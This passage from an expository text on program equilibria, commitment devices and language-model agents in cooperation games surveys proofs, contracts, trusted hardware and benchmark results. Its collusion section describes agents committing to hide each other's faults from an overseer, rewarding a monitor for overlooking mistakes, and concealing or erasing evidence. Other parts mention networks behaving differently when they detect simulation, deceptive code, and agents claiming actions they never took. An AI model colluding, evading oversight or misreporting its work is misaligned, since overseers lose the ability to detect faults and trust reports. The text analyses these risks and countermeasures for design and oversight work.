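No computer can run the original FairBot, because its search for a proof may never end. Critch limits the search to proofs of at most *k* characters. Two FairBots with this limit cooperate if *k* is large enough, but find no proof and defect if it is too small. He reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument.

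Critch's theorem also covers programs that different people have written independently. Each program must cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and its limit on proof length must be higher when the other program's code is longer. Both limits must also exceed some threshold. The theorem guarantees that this threshold exists, but searching all proofs up to that length may be impractical because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length.

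### Cooperating on the basis of a simulation

It would be simpler to run the other program and copy what it does. This works if the other player submits a program second, knowing that it will face a copier. But if both players submit copiers, each program runs the other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a small change:

*With probability e, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do what it does.*

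When two of these programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates without running a simulation. Each earlier program in the chain then copies the choice of the program it simulated, so both players cooperate with certainty. Each chain has an average of 1/e runs, or ten if e is 1/10.

Now suppose Bob submits a program that always defects. Alice's program cooperates with probability e and otherwise copies his defection, so Bob's expected payoff is:

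e × 0 + (1 − e) × (−2) = −2(1 − e)

He would get −1 by cooperating, so he gains nothing by defecting as long as e is at most 1/2. Randomising doesn't help him either. If his program cooperates with probability p, his expected payoff is −2(1 − e) − p + 2(1 − e)p². This curve bends upwards, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1.

The limit on e depends on the payoffs. It is 2/3 for the version of the dilemma in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), where the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. A smaller e makes the program harder to exploit but slower to run. With e = 1/10, Alice averages −2.3 against a defector, 0.3 less than if she had always defected.

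With three players, each program has two others to simulate, and each run starts 2(1 − e) new runs on average. If e is below 1/2, this is more than one, so the simulations multiply and may never stop. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to decide how many levels of simulation to run, and passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates, so that those programs always have fewer levels left. These programs can reach any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimax payoff. Without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

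Players who choose different methods can still cooperate. In a 2022 note, Oesterheld proves that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulation-based program cooperate with one another if e is small enough and PrudentBot tolerates an opponent that occasionally cooperates with a defector. The exact-matching program cooperates with none of them. Robustness still has no agreed definition. For example, it is unclear how harshly a program should punish an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

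### Promises that depend on other promises

Programs are one kind of conditional commitment. In 2010, Adam Kalai and three colleagues studied a more general kind of game, in which each player chooses a commitment device that responds to the other players' devices. In such games, promises that depend on each other can be impossible to keep together. If Alice promises to do whatever Bob does, and Bob promises to do the opposite of what Alice does, they cannot both keep their promises.

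Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each device respond to the other player's choice of device rather than directly to their action. Once everyone has chosen a device, the devices together determine all the actions. The result is similar to Tennenholtz's. Players can support a target outcome by committing to it and to punishing anyone whose device doesn't match. This assumes that the devices are binding, that each can recognise the others, and that the players have no private information about the game. The devices in the proof also cooperate only with the exact devices specified in advance, so they are as brittle as matching programs.

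Private information is a serious obstacle to efficient agreements, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem showed for a buyer and a seller. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023) let commitment devices decide whether to reveal a player's private information as well as how the player acts. They prove that the players can then reach any achievable outcome, efficient or not, that gives each of them, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect if the others punished it.

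The earlier trading example, with both values spread evenly between 0 and 1, shows what this adds. Let each side choose a device that reveals its true value and trades at the midpoint of the two values whenever the buyer's is higher, but only if the other side has chosen the matching device. Otherwise, the device reveals nothing and refuses to trade. A buyer with value b can then expect to gain:

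∫ from 0 to b of (b − s)/2 ds = b²/4

This averages 1/12 over all buyers, and sellers also average 1/12, so together they share the whole gain of 1/6 without outside money. Because the disclosure has to be true, buyers no longer need a reward for not posing as buyers with lower values.

The disclosure also has to be conditional. A buyer who proved how much she valued the good before the seller had committed to a price would probably pay nearly that much. Di Giovanni and Clifton give the example of a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is. The inspectors would also see the army's weak point, and the other country could attack there. A conditional device lets the first country admit inspectors only if the other has bound itself not to exploit what they learn.

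The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- Players can prove their private information and can't fake it.
- Their devices are binding and can recognise one another.
- They can keep information from a player who deviates while sharing it with the rest.
- They all trust a common source of randomness.

If players can only report their information without proving it, they again have an incentive to lie, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit applies again. Di Giovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the transparency and ability to commit that their result requires.

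A program based on Oesterheld's can replace the exact-matching devices. Because it occasionally cooperates without checking, a player might gain a little by deviating. If it cooperates without checking with probability 1/100, the gain is at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game. Agents that show each other their code may also reveal information they want to keep private. One suggestion is to put copies of the agents in a sealed computing environment, where they can read each other's code but can report only the resulting decisions. If a copy tries to send out any other information that another agent has refused to disclose, the system deletes everything inside.

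### When the agent is a neural network

All these results assume that the code a player submits is the code that later acts, and that reading or running it shows what it will do. A neural network doesn't automatically satisfy either assumption. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, and Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Even someone who has every weight may be unable to tell whether the network will keep a promise.

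This makes proof-based cooperation very hard, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large network. Simulation is more promising, since nobody has to understand a network to run it. But the simulation has to give the network the same input as the real interaction. A network that could tell the two apart might cooperate in the simulation and defect afterwards. Di Giovanni and Clifton's program guards against this by hiding from each program how deep in the chain of simulations it is. Hiding the difference from a capable model would be harder, because ordinary details such as dates or web search results could reveal it.

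Rare failures are also hard to find by running a network. If the network breaks its promise in one interaction in 100, an observer needs about 300 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it breaks the promise only when its input contains a particular phrase, ordinary trials may never reveal the problem.

Lin and colleagues propose using readable source code as the policy instead of a neural network. A language model reads the opponent's code, writes a program in response, and revises it based on its score and tests of whether it runs. They tried this on small coordination games and a grid game about gathering food. A language model can misread code, though, so this is weaker than a proof. The commitment also covers only the decisions made by the code itself. If the program calls a neural network to choose an action, the other agent can't tell from that line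 which action it will choose.

### Contracts, mediators, hardware and reputation

Nobody can read a promise directly from a network's weights, so other arrangements have to make an agent's commitment credible. These arrangements differ in what holds the agent to its promise and in what others can check.

| Arrangement | Why breaking the promise is costly or difficult | What others can check |
|---|---|---|
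| Enforceable contract | A court can make the agent's owner pay | What the agent did |
| Mediator | The mediator holds a deposit or controls the agent's actions | What the mediator reports |
| Smart contract | A program on a shared ledger keeps the deposit | The program and the payments |
| Trusted hardware | Outsiders can't easily alter the agent while it runs | Which network is running |
| Reputation | Future partners may refuse to cooperate | The agent's past behaviour |

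A contract doesn't require anyone to understand the network, as long as a court can establish what the agent did. Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall* that contracts leave things out and cost a lot to enforce. To enforce a promise to randomise, a court would need to see many decisions. If a firm promised to hire three in five applicants without degrees and hired only 40 out of 100 such applicants, that would be strong evidence that it had broken its promise, since a shortfall of 20 is about four standard deviations.

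A mediator can act sooner than a court. It might hold deposits, or run both agents itself and carry out their actions only if both keep to the agreement. The agents then have to trust the mediator. Schlegel and Sun cite work on auctioneers who exploit what they learn from bids, a practice that can make many standard auction designs unworkable without some further commitment.

A smart contract can do part of the mediator's job. It is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could deposit 3.01 and lose it by defecting, which would work like the fine described earlier. Anyone can read the program and confirm that the deposits are there. But the program can respond only to what is recorded on the ledger. If the agents act elsewhere, someone has to report their actions, and the players have to trust that report.

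Trusted hardware provides evidence about the agent itself. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that hides the code and data inside it from the rest of the machine and prevents outsiders from changing them. Through remote attestation, the hardware produces a cryptographic certificate showing which program it is running. Schlegel and Sun report that this protection slows computation by no more than 7% on NVIDIA's Hopper chips. They also list attacks that have extracted secrets from such environments, for instance by timing memory use.

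Attestation can prove that a network has the same weights as one that an auditor has tested, but not that the network passed the right tests. It also has to cover the whole agent, because the same weights may behave quite differently if the owner can change the prompt, add a tool or filter the output. Attestation also does not rule out a second copy that runs on another machine and has made no promise.

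Reputation requires the least technology. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each stops cooperating for good if the other defects. A defector gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. If each round is followed by another with probability d, the expected number of later rounds is d/(1 − d), so defecting brings no net gain when d is at least 1/2. The simulation-based program has the same threshold, because its e plays the same role as 1 − d, the chance that the repeated game ends.

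Reputation can make a commitment credible only if the players care enough about the future and can see who defected. For AI agents, it also matters whether the agent making the promise is the one that earned the good record. An owner can retrain a network and keep its name, or drop a bad record by starting again under a new name. Attestation could link a record to particular weights, but every update would then start a new record.

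### Committing to forget

Some of the most useful promises concern what an agent will do with information. Suppose a data set is worth 10 to a buyer if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and each is equally likely. The seller knows whether the data is good and could sell good data elsewhere for 6. A buyer who can't inspect the data will pay at most 5, so a seller with good data refuses. Letting the buyer inspect it first doesn't solve the problem, because the buyer would then have the information and no need to pay for it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox.

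Schlegel and Sun suggest that the buyer could commit to forgetting. An AI agent would inspect the data inside a trusted execution environment and then either buy it or forget everything it had learned, so it couldn't use or resell data it hadn't bought. At a price of 8, it buys good data and each side gains 2 from the trade. People can't credibly promise to forget, which is one reason standard game theory usually assumes that players remember all they have seen and done.

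Schlegel and Sun describe further uses of forgetting. An auctioneer who forgets the losing bids can't exploit them in the next sale. A negotiator who forgets earlier offers can't hold out to look stubborn, so the two sides may settle sooner.

The other side has to verify that no copy of the information survives. Schlegel and Sun propose dividing the work among several instances of a language model that check one another's reasoning for leaks. They also mention one-time programs, which run once and then delete their secrets. Even so, the agent's answer reveals some information. A refusal suggests that the data were bad, and an agent that could name any price might encode more information in the digits of its offer.

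### Collusion between agents

Commitments can also help agents cooperate when their overseer doesn't want them to. In the story that gave the Prisoner's Dilemma its name, two suspects cooperate by keeping quiet, but the prosecutor wants them to confess. An overseer of AI agents may be in the prosecutor's position. Suppose two agents have each done careless work, and the overseer asks each to report the other's faults. Staying silent counts as cooperating and reporting as defecting, with the same payoffs as before. Without commitments, both report, but if they can read each other's code and submit the matching program, both stay silent.

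The theorems above apply whether or not an agreement serves the agents' principals, the people or firms they act for. Two pricing agents could use the same devices to promise each other high prices, and an agent could bind itself to reward a monitor for overlooking its mistakes. Trusted hardware could hide such agreements, and a commitment to forget could destroy the evidence of them.

One response is to change the payoffs. In a program equilibrium, each agent must get at least the payoff it could secure alone, so the overseer can break the agreement by raising that payoff. If she pays a reward of r for each report, an agent that reports gets at least −2 + r. Each agent gets −1 if both stay silent, so any reward above 1 rules out an equilibrium in which both always do so. Against the simulation-based program with e = 1/10, a reward above 0.8 would be enough, because that program sometimes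 stays silent even when its partner reports.

The overseer didn't have to reward honest reports when there were no commitments, but now she has to offer slightly more than 1 for each. She should also keep the reward below 2, because above that, two agents that reported each other would both come out ahead and might produce faults in order to report them.

She can also restrict the means of commitment. Agents can't rely on each other's code if they can't see it, and they can't verify a secret agreement without a channel for doing so. But the same restrictions would also block useful agreements. Alternatively, she could allow only commitments that she can read too, for example by requiring any trusted hardware to keep a log for her. The proposed judgment against RealPage combined similar measures.

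Such measures don't prevent high prices that need no agreement, like those in the model of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues.

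## How do language-model agents respond to mechanisms and commitments?

The theory of payments and commitments mostly assumes that agents play best responses, but training doesn't guarantee that a language model will. Several research groups have therefore put language models into small games, added a mechanism, and counted how often the players reached a good outcome. In some of these experiments the model only reads that a contract exists, while in others software enforces the contract, so a player that breaks it loses points.

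### Telling a model about a mechanism

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) contains 1,535 short stories that a language model wrote based on a public catalogue of AI risks. Each story has the payoffs of one of six two-player games. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. The tested model reads each story once from each side and picks an action each time, and the two actions together determine the outcome. The main score is the share of stories in which this outcome has the highest possible total payoff.

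In the revised version of the paper, 15 models reached the best total in an average of 61% of stories, with 77% in Chicken but only 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cobben and colleagues then gave six of the models extra text describing a mechanism, with each description written in four styles: conversational, formal, stressing the other side's reliability, and moral. Without the extra text, the six models reached the best total in 62% of stories and a Nash equilibrium in 44%. The table shows how the text changed these rates, in percentage points.

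| Mechanism | What each player reads | Best total | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | The other side says it will do its part | between +3 and +31 | +8 |
| Commitment device | A binding contract commits the other side to its part | +3 | +10 |
| Side payment | The other side will pay you to do your part | between +3 and +31 | −5 |
| Penalty contract | Both sides have signed, and you pay if you don't do your part | between +3 and +31 | −2 |
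| Mediator | A respected mediator advises you to do your part | +31 | −2 |

Commitment devices helped least overall. In Chicken, they raised the share of stories that ended in a crash from 6% to 38%, while messages raised it to 26%.

A best-responding player who believed the text would react the same way. In Chicken, a driver who knows that the other must swerve does best to dare. Here both drivers read that the other has committed to swerving, so both dare and they crash. If either commitment had been real, the driver bound by it would have swerved and prevented the crash. The crashes are therefore a sign that nothing enforced the contracts. Both models' decision rules stayed free, but each model responded as if the other's were fixed.

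The mediator's success is harder to explain with the theory. When two players only want to match each other, advice helps because each has reason to follow it if the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player still does better by defecting, whatever the mediator says. Yet the six models reached the best total payoff in about 93% of all stories with a mediator. If that average weights every story equally, then even if all the failures were in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players must have cooperated in at least 78% of those stories.

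The mediator's reasons may have influenced the models' choices, or the models may have just followed the advice in the prompt. The results don't distinguish these explanations, because the advice nearly always matched the action the benchmark counted as right. A mediator who recommended the harmful action would be a useful control. If models followed that advice too, anyone able to pose as a mediator could steer them.

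The benchmark compares each outcome with the equilibria of the original story, so it counts cooperation as a departure from equilibrium even where the penalty would have made cooperation an equilibrium. The drops in the last column for payments and penalties are therefore not evidence of irrational play.

This experiment measured how models respond to a description of a mechanism, since no money changed hands and no court enforced a contract. It can't show whether they would respond the same way to a mechanism that was in force. The models also gave advice in a single round on behalf of someone in the story, rather than acting for themselves over time.

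### Mechanisms that the game carries out

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, built the mechanisms into the rules of the game. They used four dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and each does best by slightly undercutting the other.
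- **Public goods game.** Three players can pay into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally.
- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to hand over more money, and a partner decides whether to share the returns.

The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues prompted each agent to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

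Under repetition, the same players meet again, and each round leads to another with probability 0.8. This is well above the 1/2 that was enough to deter defection in the earlier repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the gains and losses from defecting were the same. Under reputation, a player meets new partners each round and sees how they behaved in the past.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, all the agents voted, and the game used the winner. A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate their decisions to it, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If her partner delegates, a player then gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by acting for herself. Delegating is never worse, whatever her partner does.

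A good contract could require a lone defector to pay the cooperator 1.5. The defector would then keep 1.5, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, and the cooperator would get 1.5, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Each player would therefore do better by cooperating, whatever the other did. The defector would make this payment, whereas the designer makes the payments in Monderer and Tennenholtz's scheme.

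The results below use a scale on which 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average payoff with all models equally common | After selection for high payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | not calculated |
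| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common over 1,000 steps, as if users kept switching to better performers. Without a mechanism, this selection drives out the more cooperative models and lowers the average payoff, whereas with repetition, mediation or contracts it drives out the models that handle the mechanism badly. The models don't learn during the simulation, so the column shows the possible effect of users switching models, not of agents training against one another.

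Contracts did better than mediation at first, mainly because two of the models didn't reliably delegate their decisions to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best option but still randomised to stay unpredictable.

The agents often designed sound mediators and contracts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the mediators they proposed made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Contracts were hardest to write for the trust game, where most models produced one that supported cooperation 50% to 67% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 83% of the time. The agents voted on proposals, so one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

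Reputation did worst because the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Adding information about a partner's own earlier partners made the results worse, although in theory it helps players tell a cheat from somebody who has punished a cheat.

The software in CoopEval carried out every contract perfectly and at no cost, so the results show that these models can use an ideal contract, but not that they would get one outside the experiment. The games are also tiny, and there were only three runs per combination, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any one pairing.

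### Newer models and the wording of a game

The newer models in CoopEval nearly always defected when there was no mechanism. Earlier studies had found this tendency mainly in models trained to reason at length, but Tewolde and colleagues also found it in models without that training. GPT-4o, the oldest model they tested, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and earned less than it would have if everyone had defected, because the other models exploited it. It also had the lowest average payoff under mediation (0.24) and under contracts (0.45). Among these models, the more capable ones were less cooperative by default but better at using mechanisms that rewarded cooperation.

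Only six agents took part, so this may not be a general trend. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it reaches the best total. Among their 15 models, Claude Opus 4.5 did best at 87%, while Grok 4.1 Fast, from the same period, reached 35%.

How researchers present a game can matter more than which model plays it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both studies. As an adviser in the GT-HarmBench stories, it cooperated on both sides in 75% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. In CoopEval, where the prompt told it to maximise its own points and replaced the names of the actions with codes, it defected. Cobben and colleagues found a similar contrast within their own study by removing the stories and leaving only the payoffs:

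| Model | Both sides cooperate, story | Both sides cooperate, payoffs only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% |

On average, the models reached mutual defection, the equilibrium, in 91% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas presented without a story. Keeping the story but adding numerical payoffs had a smaller effect in the same direction, lowering the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by 10.6 percentage points across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken.

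The stories may have made the models more cooperative by reminding them of people outside the game, such as patients or voters, whose welfare the payoffs leave out. If so, a model that cooperates in a story is playing a different game, in which its utility includes those people's welfare, rather than misjudging its best response. Alternatively, the models may have learned which answer people expect to each kind of question. A designer who has to predict behaviour in a new setting would need to know which explanation is right, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine that.

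### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

Earlier work on reinforcement learning, such as a 2024 paper by Haupt and colleagues, showed that formal contracts can ease social dilemmas, but the agents negotiated only a number in a contract whose form was fixed. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let language models negotiate more of the contract's terms in a board game called CT-Bench.

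Two players cross a board of 16 coloured squares and use up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with 14 red chips, the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the neutral squares. Only a player who reaches the goal scores, getting 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over. The shortest route is six moves, so a player who takes it without giving or receiving help keeps ten chips and scores 70.

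Players who need the other colour can agree to pay for each other's moves. These agreements are not binding, and when payment is due, a player may refuse or have run out of chips. Without contracts, such promises failed 32% of the time on average, but the rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players agree on a contract before the first move. They tested three kinds:

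- **Coded trades.** A separate judge model turns the agreement into a list of squares, and the game transfers a chip whenever a player enters a listed square. A player who can't supply a promised chip scores 0.
- **Trades in ordinary language.** The judge rereads the negotiation at each turn and decides whether the agreement covers the move.
- **Coded points.** A player promises up to 20 points to the other, payable if the player who made the promise reaches the goal.

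In a test on 80 boards, six models each played against a copy of themselves. Coded trades raised the average joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The gain was largest where scores without a contract were lower. LLaMA Maverick already scored 97% without one, so it had little room to improve.

Contracts in ordinary language could be worse than none. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with coded trading contracts and 46% with trading contracts in ordinary language. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game. Each player needed two chips from the other, four in all, so the players still had to arrange about 1.4 more. They agreed on 1.4 further arrangements per game with coded contracts, but only 0.7 with contracts in ordinary language.

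The models' reasoning suggests why. When players turned down a further trade, they cited their contract as a reason 94% of the time if it was written in ordinary language and 74% of the time if it was a coded list of trades. Players with ordinary-language contracts seem to have assumed the contract already gave them what they needed. A coded list makes it easier to see which squares nobody has promised to pay for.

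### Why unequal boards go badly

On half of the boards, the red player could reach the goal alone but the blue player needed at least one red chip. Both could still gain from a deal. Suppose red pays for one of blue's moves, and blue promises red 10 of its finishing points. If both take six moves, their scores are:

| | No deal | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Red player | 70 | 20 + 9 × 5 + 10 = 75 |
| Blue player | 0 | 20 + 11 × 5 − 10 = 65 |

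Without contracts, no model found a deal on any of these boards that left both players better off than if they had never interacted. Coded trades raised the blue player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the red player's. The red player could have refused to help unless it got better terms, but it rarely used this advantage. In 49% of the coded trading contracts on these boards, the players promised to cover the same number of squares for each other.

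If the red and blue players each pay for one of the other's moves, red ends with the same 70 points it could have had alone. To do better through trades, red would have to find a route across more blue squares and ask blue to pay for them, which requires planning the route and the contract together. Wyse and colleagues suggest that models may miss such opportunities and default to equal exchanges.

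Contracts over points don't require a new route, but their terms were often one-sided. On the unequal boards, 39% of these contracts entitled only one player to points from the other. For the two Qwen models, the figure was 74%.

The red player's restraint may not be a fault from a safety point of view, since a designer may want an agent that doesn't exploit a weaker partner. But an agent that accepts equal terms because it can't find better ones may stop accepting them once it becomes more capable. Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once per board. They always paired models with copies of themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how a weak negotiator would fare against a strong one.

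### Agents that write programs for each other to read

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play program games. The models wrote programs to play on their behalf and could read their opponents' programs. Both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged.

The deceptive strategies matter because a language model can misread a program, and an opponent can exploit this by writing misleading code, much as in the tournament Oesterheld recalled. CoopEval leaves such games to future work, so it does not compare reading code with signing a contract.

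### Promises that an agent has no means to keep

In all these games, a player who promises an action can usually carry it out. Deployed agents also promise things they can't do. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) studies cases such as a chatbot that tells a user it will remind her tomorrow, although it won't run again until she writes to it. The paper calls a promise empty if it concerns something after the agent's current turn that none of the agent's tools or settings could bring about.

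Researchers can detect an empty promise as soon as an agent makes it, by checking whether the agent has the tools to keep it. In other research on broken promises, including work on models that break public promises for gain, they have to observe what the agent does afterwards.

Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The requests were for tasks such as reminding the user to pay the rent or telling her when a program had finished running. They varied which tools the agent had and whether the prompt explained what the agent could do between messages. They counted a reply as a failure if the agent made an empty promise, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or promised something feasible without calling the tool needed to do it.

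| What the agent has | Failures when the prompt explains nothing |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between sessions | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass tasks to people | 23.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its replies when it had no tools. It usually said that it couldn't do what the user had asked. But the same model judged all the replies, including its own, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

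The figure of 45.9% probably overstates how often this happens in practice. The researchers wrote just over half of the requests from templates, and these produced more failures than real commands to voice assistants did. The automatic checker was also too strict, marking some replies as empty promises when human reviewers judged them to be refusals or requests for more detail. If every such case counts as a success, the rate falls to about 31.5%.

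An agent that promises to send a reminder can turn that promise into something close to a real commitment by calling a scheduler, because the reminder then no longer depends on what the model would choose to say tomorrow. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for more detail, Tang and colleagues found that the open models did not call the scheduler for 7.6% of the feasible promises that needed it.

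The study also tested three remedies. Stating in the prompt what the agent can do cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when it had no tools, but made no difference when it had a scheduler. Adding explicit instructions to use the right tool or decline reduced failures further, but with a scheduler it also raised refusals of feasible requests by 8.8 percentage points. Checking each reply and rewriting the bad ones worked best overall. It cut failures by 42.5 points with no tools and by 12.5 with a scheduler, where refusals of feasible requests rose by only 0.8 points.

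These promises were to users, and the study didn't test what happens when another agent relies on one. Such reliance would be risky. If a pricing agent tells its rival that it will hold back tomorrow, the rival can't treat this as a commitment unless the agent will still be running tomorrow and will have access to what it said. Both depend on how someone has set up the agent, and a large language model can produce a convincing promise without information about either.

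### Using equilibrium predictions for these agents

Equilibrium analysis predicts these models' behavior fairly well when the prompt includes the payoffs and an instruction to pursue them. Under such prompts, newer models defect in a one-off dilemma and often cooperate once a contract gives cooperation the higher payoff. The crashes in Chicken also fit this pattern, since each model responded sensibly to a false description.

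The analysis is much less useful for predicting how well a mechanism will work. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support complete cooperation in equilibrium, if games with repeated rounds are likely enough to continue. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under each mechanism. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these mechanisms pass Mishra and colleagues' strict test for total payoff, because the worst new equilibrium is no worse than the old one. But passing the test doesn't show whether cooperation will increase at all. Only experiments could have revealed the average payoffs, which ranged from 0.23 to 0.80 of the way from complete defection to complete cooperation.

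Some predictions about how agents would respond to a change also failed. When Tewolde and colleagues lowered the chance of another round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation supported more cooperation, even though a good reputation should be less valuable when future rounds are less likely.

The models also respond to details of the prompt that don't change the game. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order of the options in games where the players only had to match each other, success fell by 10.5 percentage points on average. The payoffs stayed the same, so a causal game of the situation would too. To model such an agent accurately, a designer would have to add the prompt to the graph, with an arrow into the agent's decision rule. Otherwise, she might conclude from a missing arrow that the agent's policy can't change, when rewording the prompt could change it.

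Equilibrium analysis is still worth keeping when a model behaves better than the analysis predicts. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, but not when only the payoffs remained. In CoopEval's simulation, there was little cooperation without a mechanism, and selection for high payoffs nearly eliminated it. An operator who relies on a model's cooperative habits therefore has to keep testing them with the prompts and enforcement the model will meet in use, and test them again after every change to the model.

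## What must hold before a guarantee carries over to real systems?

A theorem about a causal game can cover every set of payoffs on the same graph, whereas a test covers only the situations somebody thought to try. But the theorem applies to a real system only if the game matches that system. The graph has to include every channel between the agents. The designer also has to know which parts of the system are agents, how they choose and what they believe, and be able to solve the game.

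### A channel missing from the graph

Hiding education from the firm made its best hiring rule independent of the worker's policy and left one equilibrium, in which nobody studies and the worker gets 5. Suppose the firm's hiring program can still see the email address on each application. Nine in ten graduates use a university address, as do one in ten other applicants. The graph omits the address because nobody thought of it as information about education.

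The address reopens both paths that the designer had closed. The worker's rule affects how often the firm sees a university address, which meets the observation condition. Education, the collider on the other path, influences the address, so seeing the address reopens that path to the firm's payoff.

The game now has three equilibria, in which the worker's expected payoffs are 5, 31/8 and 13/4. In the worst one, all hard workers and seven in eight lazy ones study. The firm hires everybody with a university address and half of the others. A third of the applicants without such an address are hard-working, which makes the firm indifferent between hiring and rejecting them. A hard worker gets 15/4, and a lazy one gets 11/4 whether she studies or not. Their average of 13/4 is less than the 7/2 that the worker could count on when the firm saw education directly.

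Data can sometimes show that the graph is missing a channel. Without the address, the graph predicts that the firm hires graduates and non-graduates at the same rate, but in the worst equilibrium it hires 95% of graduates and 55% of the rest. But in the equilibrium where nobody studies, there are no graduates to compare, and even test applications from invented graduates would not reveal the channel, because the firm hires everybody. The designer therefore has to check which inputs the program can access as well as what it does.

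An evaluation of several AI agents could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the operators mean to isolate the agents but overlook a message board that all of them can use. The operators' graph then has no variable for the board, even though the board can make each agent's policy depend on the others'.

Agents can also behave alike with no channel between them. Suppose an operator has one copy of a model check another copy's work, and the model overlooks a certain kind of fault one time in ten. One such fault in 100 would get past both copies if they erred independently, but one in ten will if they make the same mistakes. To represent this correlation, the designer has to add the copies' shared training to the graph as a cause of both decision rules.

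### Which parts of the system are agents?

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, defines an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper uses this definition in an algorithm that identifies agents from experiments, so the modeller doesn't have to rely on judgement alone.

Suppose a designer doesn't know whether a hiring program learns from results or follows a fixed table. The program can't see education, and half of all applicants are hard-working. She raises the firm's loss from hiring a lazy worker from 2 to 6. The average payoff from hiring is now (3 − 6)/2 = −3/2, compared with −1/2 from rejecting. A program that adapts will stop hiring, while one that follows a table will continue. If she wrongly assumed that the program adapts, she might offer payments that could never change its behaviour. The opposite mistake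 would lead her to treat its rule as fixed in her calculations when it was about to change.

The experiment can give a false negative. If the program retrains once a month, its behavior won't change until the next retraining. If the loss rises only to 3, hiring still beats rejecting, so even a perfect agent would keep its rule. The designer therefore needs to try several changes and allow time for retraining after each, which would be expensive with a large language model.

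A designer can also draw the boundary of an agent in the wrong place. For example, an overseer might ask two agents to report each other's faults, with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If each agent cares only about its own payoff, both report. But if each cares about the sum of their payoffs, they are in effect one agent making two decisions. The sum is −2 if both stay silent, −4 if both report and −5 if only one reports, so both stay silent. A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from changing one policy alone, so agents that change their policies together may still gain.

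### Policies that are only nearly optimal

Training rarely produces an exact best response, and an error that barely lowers one agent's payoff may greatly lower another's. In Letchford and Conitzer's game, the leader commits to play T with some probability and needs the follower to reply with R. She loses 2 whenever he plays L instead. Suppose the follower's learned policy earns him up to 0.06 less than his best expected payoff.

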